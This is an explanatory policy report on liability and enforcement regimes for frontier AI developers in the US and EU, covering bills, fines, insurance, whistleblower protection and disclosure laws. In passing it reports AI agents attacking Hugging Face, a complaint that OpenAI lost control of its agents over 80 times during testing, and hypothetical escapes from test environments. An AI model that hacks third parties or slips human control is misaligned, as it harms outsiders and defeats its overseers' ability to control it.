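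California's *SB 1047* would have given the Attorney General the power to sue for damages as well as penalties. Injured people would still have needed ordinary tort law to bring their own cases. If the Attorney General declined to act, a judge might never have considered the bill's careful provisions.

A cap on damages can weaken even the strictest liability rule. American nuclear operators accept something close to strict liability for a serious accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if damages from any operator's accident exceed that operator's insurance. Their liability stops at the total, currently around $16 billion, and they pay nothing for harm beyond it. Supporters can reasonably argue that this guarantees victims a large sum, whereas unlimited liability might only bankrupt one operator.

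### What the federal bills would change

The most detailed federal text is the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. It covers AI systems of every size. Individuals, groups of victims, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue, and states could pass stronger laws. Contract terms that waive victims' rights would be unenforceable. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

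Under the bill, a claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict liability, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that a surprising ability wasn't part of the design.

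The bill also makes a defect easier to prove. A court could infer one from the accident if it was a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explained it. A product that broke a safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addressed. Compliance with the law would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't settle the case, so it wouldn't provide a safe harbour. However, the bill attaches these provisions to the negligence claim and doesn't say whether they also apply to the strict liability claim.

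A bigger gap is that the strict rule applies only if the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". If an unreleased model escaped during an internal test, its developer could argue that it hadn't sold or distributed anything. The bill's test for careless design refers to the same moment. So the bill is better suited to a dangerous chatbot than to an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, to the extent that unreleased models were responsible.

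Later proposals address such accidents more directly. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called for new AI regulation, a position at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

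Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft released in October, would go further. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so the patient in the clinic would no longer have to show what the developer did wrong. This would close the gap Weil described.

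The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime. The rule would clearly cover the clinic case, because neither the developer nor its customer wanted the agent to break in. It is less clear that it would cover a terrorist who asked a model for help with a weapon and got it, since the terrorist intended the model to help. Courts would need to know whose intention counts, because the rule could reach most misuse if it is the developer's but would leave out some of the worst catastrophes if it is the user's.

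Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, but only as a principle. The Institute for Security and Technology says such liability would give OpenAI's other proposed duties consequences, and criticises the company for leaving "severe risk" undefined.

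| Text | What a claimant must show about the developer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | It failed to take reasonable care | Only the Attorney General could have sued |
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | It may miss accidents before release |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | It didn't reasonably limit its model's hacking skills | It addresses only hacking |
| CLAIM Act | The claimant needn't show carelessness | It is only a draft |
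| SAFE AI Act | Its model took an unintended action against a third party | It may miss deliberate misuse |
| RISE Act | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, if the developer met the conditions | It removes ordinary negligence claims |

### The European rule from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove carelessness.

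The directive's rules on evidence are its greatest strength. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can't exclude its liability by contract, and countries can no longer cap total liability, as the old directive allowed them to.

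But only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property they use only for work, and any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. The patient in the clinic could therefore sue, but Hugging Face couldn't. The product must also have reached the market or gone into service, so an escape from a test environment might not be covered.

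A company can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. Where it remains, it could matter for AI, because nobody fully understands how AI models work. But a developer would have to show that no one could have found the problem, not just that its own staff hadn't.

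The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with other claims, such as those brought by companies or victims of discrimination under national negligence law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It didn't contain a strict liability rule. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this had left and the case for trying again.

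### A $10 billion harm and a $5 million precaution

The size of the developer matters as much as the wording of the rule. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A $5 million precaution that removes the risk would leave society $5 million better off on average.

Now suppose the developer cares only about money and is strictly liable. It compares the $5 million with what it expects to pay victims if it skips the precaution.

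| Situation | Most it would pay after a disaster | Expected payment | Does the precaution save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full | $10 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| It has $2 billion in assets | $2 billion | $2 million | No |
| It can pay in full, but victims with half the losses can't prove causation | $5 billion | $5 million | It breaks even |
| It has $2 billion, and victims with half the losses can't prove causation | $2 billion | $2 million | No |

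The second developer would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy than spend $5 million on the precaution. Making claims easier to prove wouldn't change its decision, because $5 billion in successful claims would already take everything it had. Even if every victim could win, the developer would need at least $5 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

A defendant is judgment proof if it can't pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such defendants take too little care and engage too much in risky activities, because they don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause.

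Negligence can work better than strict liability on a defendant like this. Suppose a different precaution costs $1.5 million and halves the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut the expected payment of the developer with $2 billion from $2 million to $1 million, so the developer would refuse to spend $1.5 million on it. Under negligence, taking reasonable care removes its liability altogether, so it would spend the $1.5 million to save $2 million. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell what reasonable care required, which is doubtful for frontier AI.

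Real developers also care about their reputations and about not killing people, and the largest ones have far more than $2 billion. But a pandemic could cause trillions of dollars in damage, which even they might be unable to pay for. A large company could also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, which is why SB 1047's clause on corporate structures was useful.

### Insurance and punitive damages

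One remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance. In the first example, an insurer covering the whole $10 billion would need to charge at least $10 million if the developer skipped the precaution, and almost nothing if the developer took it. The developer would then spend $5 million on the precaution to save $10 million in premiums.

This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken precautions. Otherwise it would have to charge the same premium either way, and insurance might make matters worse by protecting the $2 billion that the developer stood to lose. Requiring $3 billion of cover wouldn't be enough, because the developer would save only $3 million in premiums. Insurers may also be unwilling to cover a catastrophe that nobody knows how to price.

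Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer can't pay, a victim can hold the deployer, the business that used the system, liable to the same extent. This would give deployers a reason to avoid uninsured developers. But a small business could face claims for a catastrophe it had no way to prevent, and it would be even less able to pay than the developer.

Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, could make up for the damages a developer avoids when some victims can't prove their case. If victims with half of $10 million in losses can't prove theirs, doubling the award to the others raises a solvent developer's expected payment from $5 million to $10 million. Doubling the award doesn't change what a developer pays if it has already run out of money.

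Weil proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that a developer can afford, in proportion to the larger disaster it risked. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an accident that costs $20 million. The developer with $2 billion ignores $8 million of the expected harm from the catastrophe. A punitive award of $400 million after the smaller accident would add $8 million ($400 million divided by 50) to its expected costs, which equals the harm it ignores.

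American law would have to change for this proposal to work. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and a developer can be dangerous without being either. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one would be twenty times. The judge would need an estimate of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the two sides' experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Still, the proposal has a great advantage over ordinary damages, because the developer pays while there is still time to prevent the disaster.

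### Can courts deal with a catastrophe?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* for relying on courts. Judges can already apply the common law, the body of rules they develop case by case, to AI. Ball contrasts this with internet services, which a federal law, Section 230, has long shielded from many suits over what users post. Ball wants Congress to require the largest developers to explain how they handle risks, bar several kinds of new state AI law for three years, and let courts award compensation for harm that actually happens. Ball's draft statute would preserve the common law, consumer protection and other general laws. Ball accepts that liability may eventually need profound changes, but expects existing rules to work well for the next few years and perhaps much longer.

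This approach spares courts from having to predict which dangers will matter, since they rule on injuries that have already happened. Developers can choose their own precautions, and those that avoid accidents don't pay damages. For frequent, moderate harms, such as those from bad medical advice, judges could build up useful precedents within several years.

The approach is much weaker for catastrophes, which frontier safety laws are supposed to prevent. A court could hear the first case about an engineered pandemic only after the pandemic, if courts were still working, and no award could compensate the people who died. The prospect of a lawsuit can still deter a developer beforehand, but the example of the $2 billion developer shows that little deterrence remains when the harm far exceeds what the company could pay.

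Courts can also order a company to stop risky conduct, as well as award damages. California has asked for such an order against OpenAI over allegedly risky conduct, after an attack that killed nobody. If the court agrees, the state will have used a general law to do part of a safety regulator's job. But a judge can act only when someone brings a case, and outsiders may not know about the danger in time.

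In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, while regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, which is a good argument for combining liability with regulation. A law could require a few basic precautions against the worst disasters and leave tort claims in place for everything else.

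### Who answers for a modified open model?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it, and its developer can't supervise the people who do. Critics of strict liability object that the developer would be liable for strangers' changes, and might stop publishing models that researchers and small companies rely on.

The AI LEAD Act tries to deal with this by sparing the developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor "reasonably anticipated". The Future of Life Institute's product liability proposal likewise treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone substantially alters the model in an unforeseeable way.

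These exceptions may protect open developers less than they seem to. People routinely remove the safeguards from open models, so a court could easily find that the developer should have anticipated it. SB 1047 went further and extended a developer's duties to modified versions, unless someone else had fine-tuned the model using a very large amount of computing power. The new EU directive is more lenient toward original developers. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as the manufacturer, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

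A fairer rule would assign liability based on where the dangerous ability came from. If someone trains a harmless model on virology data until it can design a pathogen, that person should be liable for the result. If the original model already had the ability and the user only removed its refusals, the developer should be liable, because it released a dangerous model knowing that others could remove its safeguards. Courts would need tests of the original model to tell the two cases apart. Those tests would be possible because anyone could still download the model.

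## Will the duty be enforced?

A developer has a financial reason to obey a law if breaking it would probably cost more than it gains. That depends on whether an agency will learn of the breach, bring a case and win a large enough penalty. The biggest developers could pay the fines in the American state laws with less than an hour's revenue, so deterrence depends heavily on what else enforcers can do.

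### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders respond to both the chance and the size of punishment. Multiplying the two gives the expected penalty.

A breach leads to a fine only if the enforcement agency learns of it, brings a case, and wins. Suppose an agency learns of 40 percent of breaches, brings a case in half of those, and wins half its cases. The chance that a breach leads to a fine is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If the agency never learns of breaches, the chance is zero, however good its lawyers are.

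Becker pointed out that a government can raise the expected penalty cheaply by increasing the fine, whereas catching more offenders costs money. Once a fine reaches its legal cap, the government can make it a stronger deterrent only by imposing it more often.

The table applies the 10 percent chance to an invented developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Expected penalty |
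|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI law | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 16 seconds | $2,000 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 39 minutes | $300,000 |
| New York's bill of June 2025, first violation | $10 million | About 2 hours | $1 million |
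| New York's bill of June 2025, later violations | $30 million | 6½ hours | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; here $1.2 billion | 11 days | $120 million |

These figures assume a single violation, the maximum fine and steady revenue all year. The 10 percent chance is only an illustration, since there are too few cases to estimate the real one. Courts and regulators often impose less than the maximum. The EU also uses the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would face a smaller fine than its current revenue suggests.

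Suppose this developer could earn an extra $50 million in profit by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early. If it cared only about money, a single SB 53 fine wouldn't deter it, even if the fine were certain. Under the EU act, a 4.2 percent chance of a $1.2 billion fine would be enough to deter it, because the expected fine would be about $50 million.

Even New York's original fines wouldn't have deterred the largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how the governor's amendments cut them by 90 percent. The technology trade group CCIA had objected to the higher amounts in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), calling them "significantly heavier" than California's. The cut made less difference than it seems for the largest developers, but more for a company just above the $500 million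 revenue threshold, for which $10 million is about a week's revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem because it grows with the company.

### Costs beyond a single fine

SB 53 caps the fine for each violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that promised to review its test logs weekly and skipped the reviews for a year might have committed one violation or fifty-two. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with a single release, Nolan (2026) reported that the company could face "millions of dollars in fines", which would require more than one violation.

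The number of violations a court counts can matter more than the fine for each one. In its November lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, California is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That is far less than SB 53's $1 million. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications at $1,250 each. If a judge counted OpenAI's alleged false assurances in a similar way, the older law California is suing under could produce a far larger penalty than SB 53.

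Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. Taking away the profit from a breach doesn't fully solve the problem of small fines, because the deterrent still depends on the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10 percent, a developer that stands to gain $50 million from a breach expects to give back only $5 million.

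An order to suspend a model can cost a developer much more. If the model brings in a tenth of the invented developer's revenue, a 30-day suspension would cost about $330 million in sales. The European Commission has powers that could lead to such a suspension, but SB 53 doesn't provide for one.

Damage to a company's reputation can cost it more than legal penalties do, but this seems to depend on who was hurt. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates that companies pursued by American authorities for misleading investors about their accounts lost over seven times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their share value fell only by about the amount of their legal penalties. Investors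 and customers seem to punish a company much more for cheating them than for harming strangers.

Catastrophic AI risks fall mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers, so concern for reputation may deter developers less than their promises of responsibility suggest. A business that gives an AI agent access to its own systems might still avoid a developer whose agents have broken into someone else's. Reputation would probably matter most for failures that customers could imagine suffering themselves.

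### What an enforcer needs

An agency needs staff who understand the technology, money to pay them, access to the developer's records, and authority to turn vague duties into specific rules. The four bodies most likely to oversee frontier developers have different combinations of these.

| Body | How it gets information | Can it make rules? | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Subpoenas and reports from employees | Not under SB 53 | Sue under SB 53 or general laws |
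| New York's Department of Financial Services | Incident reports and ownership disclosures | Yes | Penalise missing disclosures; the state attorney general sues over other breaches |
| EU AI Office | Demands for documents and access to models | The Commission can update some criteria and approve codes | Investigate, after which the Commission can impose fines or restrict a model |
| CAISI | Mainly voluntary cooperation | No | Nothing without new legislation |

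California's Attorney General has moved quickly. The office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Information has been harder to get. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the complaint is right, the state had to sue before it knew the full extent of the problem. The office can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and the office also handles other matters, from housing disputes to healthcare fraud.

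The EU AI Office has a stronger way to get answers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that ignores a formal request for information, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties. The invented developer could therefore be fined as much for withholding a test log as for never running the test. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, so the companies now risk fines if they leave things out.

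New York has done better at funding enforcement than at securing the expertise for it. The Department of Financial Services will charge large developers fees to fund its AI programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details. The department can fine a developer that breaks this rule up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The hypothetical developer earns that much in about five minutes. The ban on operating could matter far more than the fine if the state can get a court to enforce it.

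The department has long supervised banks and insurers but has much less experience judging AI safety. Such arrangements are common. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies responsible for AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. An established agency already has lawyers, investigators and legal powers, so it can start sooner than a new one. But it may treat AI as secondary to its other work, or look mainly for the kinds of wrongdoing it already knows.

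CAISI has the opposite problem, because it tests advanced models but can't punish a developer. The Great American AI Act would have turned it into something close to a regulator and authorised $100 million a year for it. Bullock considers this one of the draft's main strengths. Federal agencies have far more money and expertise than state ones, and Bullock argues that the government should start building capacity now because a few months won't be enough once a crisis arrives.

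However, Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised money in a separate bill. Even $100 million is less than the hypothetical developer earns in a day. Agencies and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. Contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 have since joined both California's emergency services office and AI developers, according to the affiliations that Ziosi and colleagues list.

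A well-funded agency might still choose not to act, especially if its political leaders dislike the law. A state attorney general can check an unwilling federal department, though SB 53's penalties also depend on a single office.

### Employees who report dangers

Outsiders often learn of corporate wrongdoing from people inside the company. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17 percent of them to light, more than auditors (10 percent) or the federal securities regulator (7 percent). Employees are likely to matter at least as much in AI, because a skipped test or a disabled monitor leaves little for outsiders to see.

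The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers from punishing covered employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

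Protection for reports of danger is essential, because a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking the law. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model gives substantial help with making a pathogen. The company's framework doesn't prohibit release in that case, and the company plans to publish the result truthfully and release the model. SB 53 permits this, so if it protected only reports of illegal acts, the company could fire the researcher for warning the government.

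The Great American AI Act protects employees who report violations of federal law, which Bullock says adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers. This broader coverage matters most where safety law is weakest, because employees can report fewer dangers as violations when the law forbids less. It also matters because an engineer may recognise a danger without knowing whether it is illegal.

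Companies may worry that broad whistleblower protection would let employees leak trade secrets over ordinary disagreements about risk. SB 53 limits that risk by requiring reasonable cause and by protecting reports to officials or responsible managers, but not to the press. It also covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition could exclude contractors, as well as a software engineer who happens to discover that a monitoring system has been disabled. California's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer, but only if disabling the system seemed to break a law.

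SB 53 lets a successful whistleblower recover legal fees but offers no reward. Research by Dyck and colleagues suggests that rewards make a large difference. In healthcare, where employees who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But a well-paid AI researcher who speaks up risks their career, and recovering legal fees wouldn't make up for losing it.

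From January 2027, the Attorney General will publish annual anonymised reports based on what employees disclose, according to the National Law Review. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to the bill's text on CounselStack, a legal database. A warning about a dangerous but legal practice could therefore lead to a change in the law.

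However, employees can report only what they know. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. A whistleblower law wouldn't have exposed the attack sooner unless someone at OpenAI had noticed the warning signs.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a clear example of an AI law that is legally binding but rarely enforced. Employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

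For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice about their use of a tool.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion that people reached from other factors. An employer could decide that its recruiters gave a score no more weight than a candidate's experience, and conclude that it didn't need an audit.

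Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it or tell the city. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Applicants were also unlikely to complain about a tool they didn't know an employer was using, so employers that broke the law by not telling them were less likely to face a complaint.

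The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Some of these may have been lawful, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the department was missing most of what a closer look would reveal.

The publication requirements in frontier AI laws should be easier to enforce than New York City's hiring law. The city has a huge number of employers, but there are only a handful of large frontier developers, and an official could check in an afternoon whether each has published a framework. Duties that the public can't observe seem harder to enforce, as with the hiring law. For example, a developer initially decides whether an event was a critical safety incident, and the public can't complain about incidents it doesn't know about.

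A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring companies to record the exemptions they claim. If every New York employer that used a hiring tool without an audit had to file one page explaining why it didn't need one, the city could check a sample. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep a list of the serious events they decided not to report, with reasons, and let officials inspect it.

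### The record to December 2026

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The best-known complaint under it, over GPT-5.3-Codex, hasn't led to any public action. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). But the state turned to older laws over the Hugging Face attack. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit by four advocacy groups against five developers, uses one of those laws.

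The lack of penalties could mean that developers are obeying SB 53, that it requires so little that they haven't broken it, or that breaches have gone unnoticed. State officials said the most serious known incident didn't meet the act's reporting threshold, which supports the second explanation, at least for incident reporting.

The EU's record is shorter, since the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. Constantin reports that on 9 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

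The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wanted to know whether the summer's breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the EU had announced neither a formal investigation nor a fine against either company.

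Cases under other European technology laws suggest how long a decision might take. The Commission opened investigations of Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined them in April 2025. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. At those speeds, a case opened against an AI developer in January 2027 would end in 2028 or 2029. It could take longer, because the developer can argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers its tests.

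Politics may also hinder enforcement. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. His view is a forecast about governments, and the Commission's requests are some evidence against it. A better test will come if the Commission finds a serious breach and must decide whether to impose a large fine on an American company.

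### When the duty starts

A law's duties can take effect before anyone can enforce them, and until someone can, the expected penalty for breaking them is zero. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines, even the $20,000 in the table, for at least a year.

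Legislators can also postpone a duty. The EU's duties on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026, the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The delay didn't affect the safety duties on general-purpose models, so a headline about postponing the AI Act can mislead readers about what frontier developers must do.

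Illinois's audit duty starts in January 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, according to Hashim and colleagues, so even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Eighteen months is a long time in AI. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it had classified as a high cybersecurity risk, and five months later its agents attacked Hugging Face. If Congress had passed the act on the day of that release, most of its measures would still have been more than a year from taking effect when the attack happened.

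A late start also gives opponents time to weaken or cancel a duty before anyone has to comply with it. A three-year bar on state AI laws, like the one in the Great American AI Act, could stop Illinois's audits before the first one began if Congress passed it in 2027.

Some delay is reasonable, because an agency has to hire staff and write rules, and companies need time to prepare. If a law takes effect too early, companies may break it openly before the agency is ready to respond, and conclude that it never will be. But a developer can report a break-in or keep its test records as soon as a law passes, while an audit of its safeguards may need standards that don't exist yet. A legislature could bring the simple duties into force within weeks and set a later date for the audits, so that the first auditors would have a year or two of records to examine.

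## Do weak provisions do any good?

Weak provisions can do good when someone uses the information they produce and when they leave room for stronger rules. A duty to publish information places little burden on a company, and officials may learn a lot from what it publishes. But the same duty can do harm if Congress lets it replace a stronger state law.

### What a modest duty can produce

A duty to publish lets outsiders check a company's statements, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. Securities law also often lets investors sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares.

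A modest law can also give an agency practice at regulating AI. Bullock thinks AI may need serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two, so he wants Congress to start building federal capacity now. But officials can learn only from the information a law gives them, and a one-paragraph incident report will teach them less than testing the model would. Congress could also pay for expertise without regulating anyone. King wants it to invest heavily in CAISI's technical work whether or not CAISI becomes a regulator.

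A weak law's public failure can help by showing what needs to change. After the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, legislators had a specific clause to fix, and OpenAI asked for specific amendments. Without SB 53, they would probably have been arguing about whether California needed such a law.

### What happened under other disclosure laws

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required American manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed chemical every plant released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law set no limit on emissions, so a plant could comply by reporting an enormous release without reducing it.

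Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list nevertheless fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

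Pollution probably fell less than companies reported. A plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a set amount, and Bennear (2008) calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* that plants dropping below that amount could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* that government air monitors didn't always show the large cuts companies had reported. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so it's hard to say how much of the decline came from disclosure.

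Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County were for years a favourite example of successful disclosure. From 1998, inspectors gave restaurants a letter grade to display near the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

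The health benefit has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same drop in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho also reports that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grades.

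*The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) argues that disclosure changes behaviour when people use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond. Pounds of benzene are easy to compare across plants and years, and a diner can read a letter grade before choosing where to eat. By contrast, a business choosing between two AI models under SB 53 gets two prose reports, each written by the seller and probably based on different tests.

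The inventory seems to have had some effect even though people living near a chemical plant usually weren't its customers, just as most victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be customers of the developer. Investors may have read a high figure as a warning of lawsuits, clean-up costs and new regulation. If so, disclosure worked partly because companies also faced stronger laws. An alarming model report would likewise matter more to investors if it could lead to a lawsuit or a blocking order.

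### From SB 1047 to the federal bills

American frontier AI legislation began with a strong bill and got weaker before it got stronger. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After that bill was vetoed in September 2024, California passed the weaker SB 53, which imposed publication and reporting duties. New York's RAISE bill also lost its audit requirement and release ban, and its final text was close to SB 53. Illinois brought back the audit requirement in 2026, and by December members of Congress were proposing to place government evaluators inside companies and require approval before release.

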